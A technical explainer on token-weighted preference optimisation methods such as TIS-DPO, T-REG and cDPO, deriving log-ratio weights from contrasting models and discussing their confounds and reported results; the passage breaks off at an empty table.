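The algebra is correct, but the hypothesis assumes the conclusion by setting each log-ratio equal to the reward its token adds. The researchers concede that their assumptions "may be a little strong". TIS-DPO's prompt-based weights depend on these assumptions even more, because they use the log-ratios one at a time. Random errors partly cancel in a sum over a long answer, but in TIS-DPO each error affects the weight of its own token.

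### Text that the model did not write

Scores for whole responses are easier to check than token weights because human labels exist for whole responses. On pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, the sign of DLMA's score agreed with the human label 51.0% of the time for Llama2-7B and 53.6% for Llama2-13B; guessing would give 50%. On pairs the models wrote themselves, agreement rose to 79.4% and 80.4%.

Noisy labels can't explain the low figures, because GPT-4 agreed with the same labels 85.2% of the time when told to put harmlessness first. Liu and colleagues instead attribute the low figures to the source of the text. Two answers from another source may differ in many ways besides harmlessness, and those differences also affect the log-ratio. A model's own answers are more alike in other respects, so harmlessness is the main difference between them.

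Another possible reason is that the small models could not judge these pairs by any method. When the researchers asked them directly which answer was better, Llama2-7B agreed with the human labels 52.2% of the time and Llama2-13B 53.9%, while Llama2-70B reached 62.3%. But on self-generated pairs, the two smaller models reached only 56.8% and 60.6% when asked directly, far below the log-ratio score's agreement. The origin of the text therefore seems to matter more for the log-ratio than for direct questioning.

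The figures of about 80% should also be discounted, because the pairs came from the same kind of opposite prompts that produced the scores. The sum of log-ratios is, on average, positive for an answer sampled under $p^+$ and negative for one sampled under $p^-$. $R$ is therefore usually higher for the positive prompt's answer, whatever its quality. Much of the agreement may reflect how often that answer was the less harmful one.

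A better control used pairs that the model wrote under one shared prompt. GPT-4's preference still rose with $R$ on these pairs, while on the original dataset it was about the same at every level of $R$.

The results were similar for RLCD's preference models, which were trained only on prompt-generated pairs. Yang and colleagues tested them on 2,000 existing human-labeled comparisons. On harmlessness, the models matched the human labels 52.4% of the time when LLaMA-7B had generated the training pairs and 55.9% when LLaMA-30B had. On helpfulness, the figures were 64.4% and 66.7%. Prompting with "helpful" and "unhelpful" apparently captures what those annotators wanted better than prompting with "harmless" and "harmful" does.

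In TIS-DPO, prompt-based weights did little better than plain DPO on existing datasets, and sometimes did worse. To test whether this was because of where the text came from, Liu and colleagues had LLaMA2-7B write new pairs under opposite prompts, as in RLCD, and trained on those. They then used Llama-Guard to count how many of each model's responses to harmful requests were safe, and two other models to score harm and helpfulness.

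| Training on self-generated pairs | Safe responses | Harm score (lower is better) | Helpfulness score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 49.8% | 6.8 | 7.3 |
| RLCD | 57.8% | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| TIS-DPO with prompt-based weights | 68.3% | 3.7 | 7.9 |
| TIS-DPO with DPO-based weights | 81.3% | 2.1 | 7.5 |

Prompt-based weights now beat DPO by 18.5 points. The researchers conclude that the prompts did poorly in the original experiment because the dataset's text differed from what the model itself would write. PKU-SafeRLHF consists of answers from Llama-family models, so if this is right, even text from closely related models can differ enough to make the log-ratio unreliable.

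However, the experiment changed the labels as well as the text. In the new pairs, the winning response is defined as the one generated under $p^+$. Because the two prompted models generated the winning and losing responses, the log-ratio measures exactly how strongly each token indicates which model produced it. The weights should do well in this setting even if the prompts have little to do with what people prefer. A cleaner test would have kept the model's own text and had people label it.

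Even with this advantage, the prompt-based weights scored 13 points lower in safety than the DPO-based ones, compared with a gap of 21 points on the original dataset. Their helpfulness score was still higher. A log-ratio that correctly identifies the writer is evidently not always the best weight for training.

The self-generated pairs did not produce a safer model either. The 68.3% is below the 74.4% that plain DPO reached with the original, human-labelled pairs. In the DLMA paper, by contrast, GPT-4 preferred the DLMA model in 45% of comparisons with a model trained by DPO on human labels, and preferred the human-label model in 34%. However, GPT-4 also considered helpfulness and detail, and the questions came from the dataset's own test set.

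### Scoring an answer as its own rewrite

*T-REG* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) prompts the model as an editor instead of an assistant. The prompt contains the user's question and the complete answer, and asks for a rewrite that stays close to the original. The "better" version asks for a more helpful, correct, coherent and concise answer, and the "worse" version asks for the reverse. The developer then runs the original answer through the model as though it were the rewrite and records the token probabilities under each version.

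In the *Frankenstein* pair, the winning response names the right author but the wrong year. An editor who knows the book would keep "Mary" when improving the answer and might change it when making the answer worse, so "Mary" should score high. The editor would correct "1828" when improving the answer, so the false date should score low. TIS-DPO's helpfulness prompts are less likely to detect the false date, because an assistant can be unhelpful by declining to answer. The editing template also lets the model read the whole answer before scoring the first word, whereas TIS-DPO's prompts give it only the question and the preceding tokens.

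T-REG's token score is

$$h_t = \sigma\left(\log \frac{\pi(y^t \mid x_{\text{better}}, y^{<t})}{\pi(y^t \mid x_{\text{worse}}, y^{<t})}\right) - 0.5$$

where $x_{\text{better}}$ and $x_{\text{worse}}$ are the two filled-in templates. The logistic function of $\log(a/b)$ is $a/(a+b)$, so the score is the "better" template's share of the two probabilities, minus one half. It runs from −0.5 to 0.5 and is zero when the templates agree. Probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10 give a score of 0.25, and probabilities of 0.02 and 0.20 give −0.41. The logistic function limits extreme ratios smoothly, so T-REG needs no clamp.

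Zhou and colleagues object to relying on such scores alone, because nothing guarantees that the scores of single tokens add up to the annotators' ranking. A losing response could have a higher total than the winning one. DLMA's near-chance agreement on PKU-SafeRLHF suggests that this can happen in almost half of all pairs. T-REG therefore keeps the DPO loss, which learns the ranking from the labels, and adds the token scores as a regularizer, a secondary term that steers training without replacing its main objective:

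$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{T-REG}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\left[m \sum_{t \in y_w,\, y_l} \beta\, h_t \log p_t\right], \qquad m = \sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$$

Here $p_t$ is again the trained model's probability for token $t$, and the sum covers both responses. The factor $m$ is the one that makes DPO's updates larger for pairs the model ranks wrongly, and training treats it as a constant. The constant $\alpha$ sets the regularizer's strength.

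Differentiating the loss shows that T-REG pushes a token's log-probability by $\beta m (1 + \alpha h_t)$ in a winning response and by $-\beta m (1 - \alpha h_t)$ in a losing one. Its updates are therefore those of DPO with token weights of $1 + \alpha h_t$ and $1 - \alpha h_t$. The researchers tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.5, which keeps the weights between 0.75 and 1.25, while TIS-DPO's weights range from 0.61 to 4.48 in a winning response. T-REG's narrow range limits the effect of a badly wrong score, and the response's label still determines whether each token's log-probability is pushed up or down.

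T-REG's gains over DPO were fairly large for such a mild correction. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, T-REG raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 47.0% to 50.8%, adjusted for the judge's preference for long answers. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions and uses GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and opponent. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder queries, the win rate rose from 35.9% to 40.3%. With Gemma-2-9B-it, the gains were 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.6 points on Arena-Hard.

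Most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers removed $m$ from the regularizer. Scores on the two benchmarks fell to 48.0% and 35.1%, the second slightly below DPO's. Without $m$ in the regularizer, the push on a winning token is $\beta(m + \alpha h_t)$. As the model learns to rank a pair correctly, $m$ shrinks towards zero, and a negative token score can then reverse the label's push. The poorer results fit the view that prompted scores are useful for adjusting the labels' signal but not for reversing it.

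The same experiments compared the prompted scores with token scores derived from a DPO-trained model. The DPO-derived scores gave 49.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and 36.9% on Arena-Hard, so prompting did better here, whereas in TIS-DPO it came last. The data may partly explain this difference. For each prompt, the model being trained had written five answers, and a separate reward model had picked the best and the worst, so the log-ratio was computed only on the model's own text. Both models had also already learned to follow instructions. In a further test, where one of the six answers per prompt came from GPT-4 Turbo, adding T-REG to a method designed for data from mixed sources still raised the AlpacaEval 2 result from 76.7% to 78.0%.

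### What the prompts evoke

The log-ratio does not depend on the preference labels with any of these prompts, so swapping the winning and losing labels throughout the dataset would leave every $s_t$ unchanged. This protects the weights from some confounds in the data, such as a difference in length between winning and losing responses, because the prompted model has not trained on either.

The drawback is that the annotators' judgements can't correct the prompts. If annotators marked answers down for false claims, prompts about harm would not reflect that. Some PKU-SafeRLHF labels reflect a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, but each of TIS-DPO's prompt pairs mentions only one of the two. T-REG's template covers more qualities but specifies in advance whether each is good or bad. It treats verbosity as a fault, which would conflict with the labels if the annotators liked detailed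 answers.

Prompts also have side effects. TIS-DPO's two helpfulness prompts are worded almost identically, as the RLCD rule recommends, but in its harmlessness pair, only the harmless prompt mentions refusing and security. $\pi^+$ may therefore favour refusal language even where the annotators would have preferred a safe and useful answer.

Two examples in the DLMA paper suggest that a prompt's wording can appear in the model's response. One of the paper's negative prompts tells the model it can "generate any kind of content". In reply to a user who wanted to break up a marriage, the model wrote that it was "able to generate content" that might help. Its suggestions for embarrassing someone began with "By generating content". The response pairs in these two examples had the highest scores among the paper's examples, 29.9 and 50.2. The words "generate" and "content" probably contributed to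 those scores, although neither is harmful. This may not matter much when scoring a whole response, but token weights would emphasize the wrong words.

The base model must also follow both prompts. A model trained only to continue text may not treat a system prompt as an instruction. If the prompts have no effect, every weight is 1 and TIS-DPO reduces to TDPO. This may have happened with LLaMA2-7B. The prompt-based version and TDPO have identical reported scores on four automatic measures, on both PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. A copying error could also explain the match. The DLMA researchers reduced the risk by first fine-tuning Llama2 to follow instructions.

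Even in a model that follows instructions well, the earlier part of a response can weaken the prompt's effect on later tokens. Once the losing answer about hacked data has recommended pseudonyms and encryption, the model is likely to assign high probability to similar advice under either prompt. The log-ratios would then be largest near the start of the response and shrink later, even if the worst advice came at the end.

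A safety-trained model may follow the positive prompt and ignore the negative one. If it refuses harmful requests even when prompted to be a "harmful assistant", both prompts give "unethical" a high probability, and the word gets a weight near 1. DLMA's results over repeated rounds of training are consistent with a shrinking contrast between the prompts. After the first round, GPT-4 preferred the new model to its starting point in 55% of comparisons on PKU-SafeRLHF and the starting point in 8%. In the second round the figures were 33% and 23%, and in the third 21% and 18%. The models also had less room to improve each round, so the prompts may not be the only cause of the smaller gains.

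A milder negative prompt might help. Liu and colleagues also tried a pair in which both prompts request helpful and detailed answers, but only the positive one adds ten rules on topics such as privacy, law and misinformation. They report similar effects but give no figures. Because this negative prompt doesn't request harm, safety training would not lead a model to disregard it. However, the contrast between the two prompts may be weak if training has already taught the model the same rules.

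Some tasks have no obvious opposite prompts. Liu and colleagues left the prompt-based version out of their experiments on summarising Reddit posts because they found suitable prompts hard to design. They asked GPT-4 to judge the summaries on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and coherence. A summary can be bad because it leaves out the main point or includes too much, so a prompt for a bad summary could produce either fault.

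Yang and colleagues faced a similar problem with story outlines and wrote three pairs of prompts, on interest, form and relevance to the premise. Human raters clearly preferred the resulting model's outlines to those of the original LLaMA-7B. But when the more capable LLaMA-30B generated the training pairs, asking it which outline in each pair was better gave more useful labels than assuming that the positive prompt had produced the better one. GPT-4 preferred the outlines from the variant that used LLaMA-30B's judgments by 63.6% to 36.4%.

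## Fine-tuning one model on winning responses and one on losing responses

Prompted models never use the annotators' labels. Supervised fine-tuning brings the labels in by splitting each preference pair. Liu and colleagues put the prompts and their winning responses in one dataset, $D_w$, and the same prompts with their losing responses in another, $D_l$. They then train two copies of the original model, one on each:

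$$\pi^+ = \arg\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{D_w}\left[-\log \pi(y_w \mid x)\right], \qquad \pi^- = \arg\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{D_l}\left[-\log \pi(y_l \mid x)\right]$$

Both runs use the AdamW optimiser with a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, a weight decay of 0.01, a batch size of 32 and three epochs (passes through the data). Each model then scores every winning and losing response in the original dataset, and the log-ratios go through the same clamp and exponential as before.

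This method doesn't require anyone to describe the desired quality in words, so it also works for summarisation, where the researchers found opposite prompts hard to write. Swapping the winning and losing labels on every pair would swap the two models and reverse the sign of every log-ratio.

### The ideal ratio when one model wrote both responses

Liu and colleagues use the log-ratio as an estimate of reward. For models trained this way, one can derive from the training procedure what the ratio would be with unlimited data. The derivation below does not come from the TIS-DPO paper.

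Suppose one model, the sampler $\pi_0$, writes both responses to each prompt independently, and an annotator picks one. Let $W(y)$ be the average win rate of response $y$, meaning the probability that the annotator prefers it to another response from the same sampler. Either of the two responses in a pair could be $y$, so its probability of being the winner is twice the probability that the sampler writes it, times its win rate. The same reasoning applies to the loser:

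$$P_w(y \mid x) = 2\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,W(y), \qquad P_l(y \mid x) = 2\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,(1 - W(y))$$

Supervised fine-tuning reaches its lowest loss when the model reproduces the distribution of its training responses. In the ideal case $\pi^+$ therefore equals $P_w$ and $\pi^-$ equals $P_l$, and the sampler's probability cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^+(y \mid x)}{\pi^-(y \mid x)} = \frac{W(y)}{1 - W(y)}$$

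A response with a win rate of $W = 0.8$ appears among the winners 1.6 times as often as the sampler generates it, and among the losers 0.4 times as often. The ratio of these two frequencies is 4, and its natural logarithm is 1.39. A response that wins half the time has a ratio of 1, regardless of how often the sampler generates it.

The same argument works for an unfinished response. Let $W_t$ be the average win rate of all the sampler's responses that begin with the same $t$ tokens. Then the log-ratio of token $t$, written $\ell_t$, is

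$$\ell_t = \log \frac{W_t}{1 - W_t} - \log \frac{W_{t-1}}{1 - W_{t-1}}$$

A token's ideal log-ratio is the amount by which the token changes the log-odds of winning. The link between log-ratios and rewards was a hypothesis with opposite prompts, but here it follows from how the models are trained, provided that "reward" means the log-odds of beating the sampler's other responses.

In the *Frankenstein* example, suppose the sampler names Mary Shelley 75% of the time and Percy Shelley 25%. Annotators prefer "Mary" to "Percy" 90% of the time, and choose at random when both responses give the same name. Responses with "Mary" then win $0.75 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 0.9 = 60\%$ of their comparisons, and those with "Percy" win 20%. The ideal $\pi^+$ gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9 and the ideal $\pi^-$ gives it 0.6, so the ratio is 1.5. For "Percy", the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.4, so the ratio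 is 0.25. The annotators ignored the date, so "1828" doesn't change the win rate and correctly keeps a weight of 1.

"Mary" gets a modest weight even though the preference depended on it, because most of the sampler's responses already contain it. The ratio measures how much better a token is than what the sampler usually writes at that point. If the sampler had written "Mary" only 25% of the time, its ratio would have been 4.

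Because $W_t$ is an average over possible endings, the first token that predicts the outcome gets the credit. If every answer about the hacked data that opens with "It" is a refusal, and refusals usually win, then "It" gets a high log-ratio and "unethical", two words later, adds little.

The log-odds of winning also depend on the opponents' rewards, so they do not exactly equal the Bradley-Terry reward. Suppose a response has a reward of 4, and half its opponents have a reward of 0 and half a reward of 4. It beats the weaker opponents 98% of the time and the equal ones 50%, so $W$ is 0.74 and the log-odds are 1.05, although its average lead in reward is 2. For a single prompt, the log-odds rank whole responses in the same order as the rewards do, but with smaller gaps between them.

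Even ideal log-ratios are small for most tokens. Over a whole response they add up to the log-odds of $W$, so in a 200-token response with $W = 0.8$ they average 0.007. A single token at the upper clamp of 1.5 would raise a response's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. Independent errors of 0.1 per token would give the total over 200 tokens a standard deviation of 1.4, about as large as the log-odds.

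### When winners and losers have different writers

The sampler's probability cancelled because the same model wrote both responses. Suppose instead that writer $A$ and writer $B$ each answer every prompt, and that the developer keeps only the pairs that $A$ wins. This could happen if someone pairs a strong model's answers with a weak model's and discards the exceptions. Let $W_A(y)$ and $W_B(y)$ be the win rates of response $y$ against responses from $A$ and from $B$. The winners then follow $A(y)\,W_B(y)$ and the losers $B(y)\,(1 - W_A(y))$, each divided by the share of pairs that $A$ wins. Extending the derivation gives

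$$\log \frac{\pi^+(y \mid x)}{\pi^-(y \mid x)} = \log \frac{A(y \mid x)}{B(y \mid x)} + \log \frac{W_B(y)}{1 - W_A(y)}$$

If the writers are identical, the first term is zero and the second is the earlier result. If they differ, the ratio also depends on how much more likely $A$ is than $B$ to write the text, regardless of what the annotators thought of it. For example, a response might win 80% of the time against either writer, but $A$ might be ten times as likely as $B$ to write it because it opens with one of $A$'s stock phrases. The ratio is then 40 instead of 4, and about 62% of its logarithm comes from the difference between the writers.

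In many datasets either writer's response can win, which weakens the effect. Suppose $A$ uses a phrase in 30% of its responses and $B$ in 3%, and the phrase doesn't affect which responses win. The table shows how often the phrase would appear in the winning and losing responses.

| Share of pairs won by $A$ | Phrase among winners | Phrase among losers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16.5% | 16.5% | 1.0 |
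| 70% | 21.9% | 11.1% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 27.3% | 5.7% | 4.8 |
| 100% | 30.0% | 3.0% | 10.0 |

The phrase gets a neutral weight only if the writers win equally often. Once $A$ wins 90% of the pairs, the phrase's weight exceeds TIS-DPO's upper clamp, so the phrase gets the maximum weight in every winning response even though it had no effect on the preferences.

Some of the difference between the writers is useful, however. If $A$ wins because it names the correct author more often, then $A/B$ is also high at the correct names. But a single ratio can't separate the reasons $A$ wins from the way $A$ happens to write.

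The table suggests a partial remedy. A developer can neutralise phrases of this kind by keeping equal numbers of pairs in which $A$ beats $B$ and pairs in which $B$ beats $A$. Using only pairs in which both responses have the same writer is cleaner, but either approach may discard a lot of data. PKU-SafeRLHF draws its answers from Llama-family models, so the differences between writers are probably smaller there than in a dataset that compares human-written responses with model-written ones, though they may not be negligible.

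### Why the contrast can be weak

Each pair contributes its prompt to both halves of the data, so the two models learn about the same topics. Winning and losing responses also share much of their phrasing, layout and typical sentence length. These shared features cancel in the ideal ratio, but most of the training still goes into learning them. The loss for $\pi^+$ uses only winning responses and the loss for $\pi^-$ only losing ones, so neither loss directly trains the models to differ. The contrast is a by-product of training them separately to imitate similar text. If the ideal probabilities of a token are 0.22 and 0.20, a 10% error in either model's estimate can hide the difference.

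The contrast weakens further when the two responses in a pair are close in quality. A response that wins 52% of the time has an ideal ratio of only 1.08. *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) observes that some rejected responses are only slightly worse than the chosen ones, while others are much worse. Supervised fine-tuning can't distinguish these cases because it never compares the two responses in a pair.

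Labelling errors have a similar effect. If a random 20% of the labels are wrong, a response with a true win rate of 0.8 appears to win $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%$ of the time, so the ideal ratio falls from 4 to 2.1.

Liu and colleagues' experiments on Reddit summaries suggested that fine-tuning one model on winning summaries and another on losing summaries produces weak contrast. They used GPT-4 to compare each model's summaries with the preferred ones in the dataset. The two fine-tuned models' win rates differed less than those of a DPO model and a reversed-DPO model. The researchers attribute the better results of DPO-based weights to this larger difference.

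That evidence concerns the quality of whole summaries, though, and a wide gap in quality doesn't guarantee accurate log-ratios for single tokens. If the two responses in most pairs are similar, the correct log-ratios are small, and models that differ more would exaggerate the preference. A developer could also train for longer to increase the contrast from supervised fine-tuning, but this encourages the models to memorise their data.

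### Scoring the same data that the models learned from

TIS-DPO trains $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ on a dataset and then uses them to weight the tokens of that same dataset. By then $\pi^+$ has been trained on every winning response three times, and $\pi^-$ has been trained on none of them, except where the same text also lost a comparison. If $\pi^+$ has partly memorized the winning responses, it will give their tokens a high probability whether or not the annotators liked those tokens. This effect is an inference from the training recipe, not a measured result.

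Suppose the sampler writes "1828" 5% of the time. Without memorisation, both models would give it a probability of about 0.05, and its weight would be 1. But if $\pi^+$ has memorised the winning response well enough to give "1828" a probability of 0.5, the ratio is 10 and the weight reaches its maximum of 4.48. Perfect memorisation could only raise the ratio for "Mary" from 1.5 to about 1.7, because $\pi^-$ already gives it a probability of 0.6. The false date would therefore get a larger weight than the name that decided the preference.

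In a losing response, $\pi^-$ has memorised the text instead. This inflates $\pi^-/\pi^+$, the weight for losing tokens, so training would penalise the true date "1818" more heavily than plain DPO would. With complete memorisation, $\pi^+$ gives every winning token a probability near 1, so the token's weight before the clamp is about $1/\pi^-$. The weight then measures how improbable the token is under a model that wasn't trained on the response.

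Statisticians avoid this kind of problem with cross-fitting, in which no model scores data that it trained on. For the contrastive models it would work as follows:

1. Divide the prompts into $K$ parts, keeping all pairs with the same prompt together.
2. For each part, train a $\pi^+$ and a $\pi^-$ on the other $K - 1$ parts.
3. Use those two models to score the part that they have not seen.

Every response pair then gets its weights from models that were not trained on it. Total training is $K - 1$ times that of a single pair of models. Two parts therefore require no more training than the original recipe, but each model trains on only half the data. With five parts, each model trains on 80% of the data, but total training is four times as much. The models for different parts will also differ somewhat, so a log-ratio of 0.5 may not mean quite the same thing in all of them.

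A developer could first try cross-fitting on a small sample to see whether it is needed. If the log-ratios of winning tokens are much lower under models that weren't trained on those responses, memorisation was inflating the weights. Cross-fitting won't remove differences between writers, since writer $A$ has the same habits in the held-out data.

### Correct and incorrect solutions in mathematics

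Mathematics problems avoid two of these difficulties, because one model can write all the solutions and a program can check the final answers. *Critical Tokens Matter* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2024) used such solutions to build a method called cDPO, based on the observation that one token can ruin a solution. In the paper's example, a model writes that someone "owed" an amount, and no continuation reaches the right answer. Making the model choose another word, such as "paid", often led it to the right answer.

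Lin and colleagues first searched for critical tokens directly by having the model complete each incorrect solution 64 times from every token. They defined the critical token as the first one from which no completion was correct and after which the success rate stayed below 5%. They found one in 199 of 200 incorrect solutions, and banning it raised the success rate of a single new attempt from zero to about 30%. But this search required about 581,000 extra tokens per solution on GSM8K, a dataset of school-level word problems, so they used a pair of contrasting models to estimate which tokens are critical.

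They sampled 64 solutions to each training problem and sorted them by whether the final answer was right. The positive model trained on one randomly chosen correct solution per problem. For the negative model, they took each problem's most frequent wrong answers until these covered half of its incorrect solutions, and used one solution for each answer. If ten incorrect solutions included three with answer $a$, two with answer $b$ and five with answers that appeared only once, the negative model would train on one solution ending in $a$ and one ending in $b$. Both models trained for one epoch at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$.

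The derivation for win rates also applies here, with $C_t$, the probability of reaching the right answer from the first $t$ tokens, in place of $W_t$. If the training solutions were random samples of the correct and incorrect ones, the ideal log-ratio of a token would be the change it makes to the log-odds of success. A token that lowers the chance of success from 30% to 1% would have a log-ratio of −3.7. So the two models estimate what the 64 completions measure, without generating any completions. Training the negative model only on frequent wrong answers biases the estimate towards common mistakes.

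Lin and colleagues don't use the plain log-ratio, however. Their contrastive estimation score is

$$\log s_t = (1 + \beta) \log P^p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \beta \log P^n(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log Z$$

where $P^p$ and $P^n$ are the positive and negative models' probabilities, and $Z$ makes the scores of all possible next tokens add up to 1. This $\beta$ is separate from the one in DPO, and they set it to 1. The score is then proportional to $(P^p)^2/P^n$. One can think of $s_t$ as the prediction of an imaginary third model, which differs from the positive model as much as the positive model differs from the negative one, and in the same direction.

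A low score marks a token as probably critical. In the loss, each token of the incorrect solution gets the weight $1 - s_t$, while each token of the correct solution keeps a weight of 1. Lin and colleagues did not reweight the correct solutions because they feared that encouraging some tokens would indirectly penalise other valid ones. Dutulescu and colleagues also reweight only the losing responses.

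The table gives invented probabilities for a position where only three words can come next.

| Next token | Positive model | Negative model | Score $s_t$ | Weight $1 - s_t$ | TIS-DPO weight in a losing response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "paid" | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| "owed" | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.65 |
| "gave" | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Both methods penalise "owed" most. But cDPO gives "gave" nearly as much weight, even though "gave" is equally probable under the two models and so carries no information about correctness. This happens because cDPO's score, $s_t$, depends on how probable a token is as well as on how much the models disagree. If the two models were identical, $s_t$ would equal the token's probability and the cDPO weight would be one minus that probability, while TIS-DPO would give every token a weight of 1.

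Part of cDPO's effect may therefore be unrelated to critical tokens. Correct and incorrect solutions share a lot of predictable text, such as restatements of the problem, and plain DPO pushes the probability of this text up in the correct solution and down in the incorrect one. Lin and colleagues think this overlap is why DPO tends to make correct solutions less probable. In cDPO, predictable tokens in the incorrect solution have weights near zero, which removes most of the downward push even where the two models agree. When the researchers trained Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, cDPO raised the probability of the correct solutions and sharply lowered that of the incorrect ones, whereas DPO lowered both.

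They tested three models, Llama-3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and DeepSeekMath with 7 billion, on GSM8K and MATH500, a set of 500 harder problems. The figures below are averages over the three models.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 30.1% |
| Better of two DPO runs | 71.3% | 30.5% |
| RPO | 75.4% | 32.3% |
| cDPO | 77.2% | 33.4% |

RPO extends the DPO loss with a supervised fine-tuning term on the correct solution and uses no token weights. It achieved more than half of cDPO's improvement over DPO on both benchmarks, which suggests that protecting the correct solutions matters a good deal. On GSM8K, cDPO's lead over RPO was 4.0 points for DeepSeekMath but only 0.4 points for Llama-3-8B.

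Lin and colleagues also doubled the learning rate for cDPO, from $2 \times 10^{-5}$ to $4 \times 10^{-5}$, to make up for weights below 1. Correct solutions kept their full weight, so they probably had a larger effect on training than in the other methods. A run with cDPO's learning rate and one constant weight below 1 on every incorrect token would show how much the choice of tokens contributes.

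### A reproduction with unequal training sets

In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) reproduced cDPO as a baseline for their own method, which trains on single tokens where the chance of success drops sharply. They followed the original procedure with three other models and sampled 64 solutions to each of the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K.

| Model | Correct solutions for $\pi^+$ | Incorrect solutions for $\pi^-$ | Incorrect per correct |
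|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,006 | 6,062 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6,797 | 19,051 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 5,566 | 9,963 | 1.8 |

The correct set has one solution per problem. Ko and colleagues describe the incorrect set as all the incorrect solutions to problems that the model solved in only some attempts. But 64 attempts at a problem would usually produce far more than 1.5 incorrect solutions, so they probably kept the original rule of selecting frequent wrong answers.

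The researchers trained both contrastive models for one epoch at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$, on solutions of up to 2,048 tokens. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. For the contrastive models, they used a rank of 8, a scaling factor of 16 and a dropout of 0.1, and added the matrices only to the feed-forward layers. They trained the final model for three epochs at $4 \times 10^{-5}$, with a DPO $\beta$ of 1 and a batch size of 8. Its LoRA matrices had a rank of 16 and were added to both the feed-forward and attention layers.

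In all three cases, the number of preference pairs in the final stage equals the number of incorrect solutions used to train $\pi^-$, so $\pi^-$ very probably scored the same solutions it had trained on. Since cDPO weights only the incorrect solutions, memorisation would always lower the scores and increase the penalties on surprising tokens. A single epoch with small LoRA matrices allows less memorisation than TIS-DPO's three epochs, and cross-fitting would remove its effect on the scores.

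Unequal numbers of examples wouldn't matter with unlimited data, because each model learns the probability of a solution given the problem, and having more incorrect solutions doesn't in itself make any token more probable under $\pi^-$. With a few thousand examples, neither model finishes learning. At the same batch size, the $\pi^-$ derived from Llama-3.1-8B takes about 50% more training steps than its $\pi^+$ and moves further from the original model. The $\pi^-$ derived from Llama-3.2-1B takes 2.8 times as many steps as its $\pi^+$.

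The ratio can then reflect how well each model has learned patterns common to both sets of responses. Suppose a phrase introduces the final answer in 60% of both correct and incorrect solutions, but the original model uses it 20% of the time. If the longer training brings $\pi^-$ to 54% while $\pi^+$ reaches only 45%, the phrase has a log-ratio of −0.18. It looks slightly like a mistake, although it is equally common in both kinds of solution.

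The two datasets also differ in their mix of problems. Each problem appears once in the data for $\pi^+$, but problems with several common wrong answers appear several times in the data for $\pi^-$. These are presumably the harder problems, so $\pi^-$ trains on more of the long calculations and specialised wording they require. Tokens typical of hard problems could then have low scores even where the reasoning is sound.

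Using one incorrect solution per problem would balance the two sets, but it would train $\pi^-$ on fewer kinds of mistake, and Lin and colleagues included several wrong answers to cover that variety. Repeating the correct solutions would equalise the number of steps but increase memorisation. With 64 attempts per problem, most problems should have several correct solutions, so a developer could instead train $\pi^+$ on as many different correct solutions to each problem as $\pi^-$ has incorrect ones. Lin and colleagues, however, chose a single correct solution per problem to make $\pi^+$ more decisive.

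## Training with DPO forwards and with the labels swapped

Supervised fine-tuning never compares the two responses in a pair, whereas DPO trains on exactly that comparison. In the third and most successful version of TIS-DPO, Liu and colleagues therefore use DPO to build both contrastive models. They train $\pi^+$ on the preference data as it stands and $\pi^-$ on the same data with the winning and losing labels exchanged. Both models start from the same model, $\pi_0$, which also serves as the frozen reference in both runs:

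$$\pi^+ = \arg\min_{\pi}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi;\, \pi_0,\, D), \qquad \pi^- = \arg\min_{\pi}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi;\, \pi_0,\, D_{\text{swapped}})$$

Each run lasts one epoch with the AdamW optimiser, a learning rate of $1 \times 10^{-5}$, a weight decay of 0.01, a batch size of 16 and $\beta = 0.1$. The learning rate is a fifth of that of supervised fine-tuning, which ran for three epochs. The token weights are then calculated from the two models' log-ratios as before.

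### How the base model cancels

Suppose that people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with some reward $r$, that the data is unlimited and that the model can represent any distribution. DPO then has a known solution, which is the reference model reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^+(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z^+(x)}$$

Swapping the labels changes the probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$ from $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$ to $\sigma(r_l - r_w)$. This is what the Bradley-Terry model gives for the reward $-r$, so

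$$\pi^-(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{-r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z^-(x)}$$

Dividing one by the other removes $\pi_0$:

$$\log \frac{\pi^+(y \mid x)}{\pi^-(y \mid x)} = \frac{2\,r(x,y)}{\beta} + \log \frac{Z^-(x)}{Z^+(x)}$$

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so the log-ratios of two responses to that prompt differ by $2/\beta$ times the difference in their rewards.

Suppose the *Frankenstein* example has only two possible responses, one naming Mary Shelley and one naming Percy Shelley. The base model names Mary 75% of the time, and annotators prefer that response in 90% of comparisons. Those 9 to 1 preference odds correspond to a reward gap of $\ln 9 = 2.20$. With $\beta = 1$, forward DPO multiplies the base model's odds of "Mary" by 9, and reversed DPO divides them by 9.

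| Response | $\pi_0$ | $\pi^+$ | $\pi^-$ | $\pi^+/\pi^-$ | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
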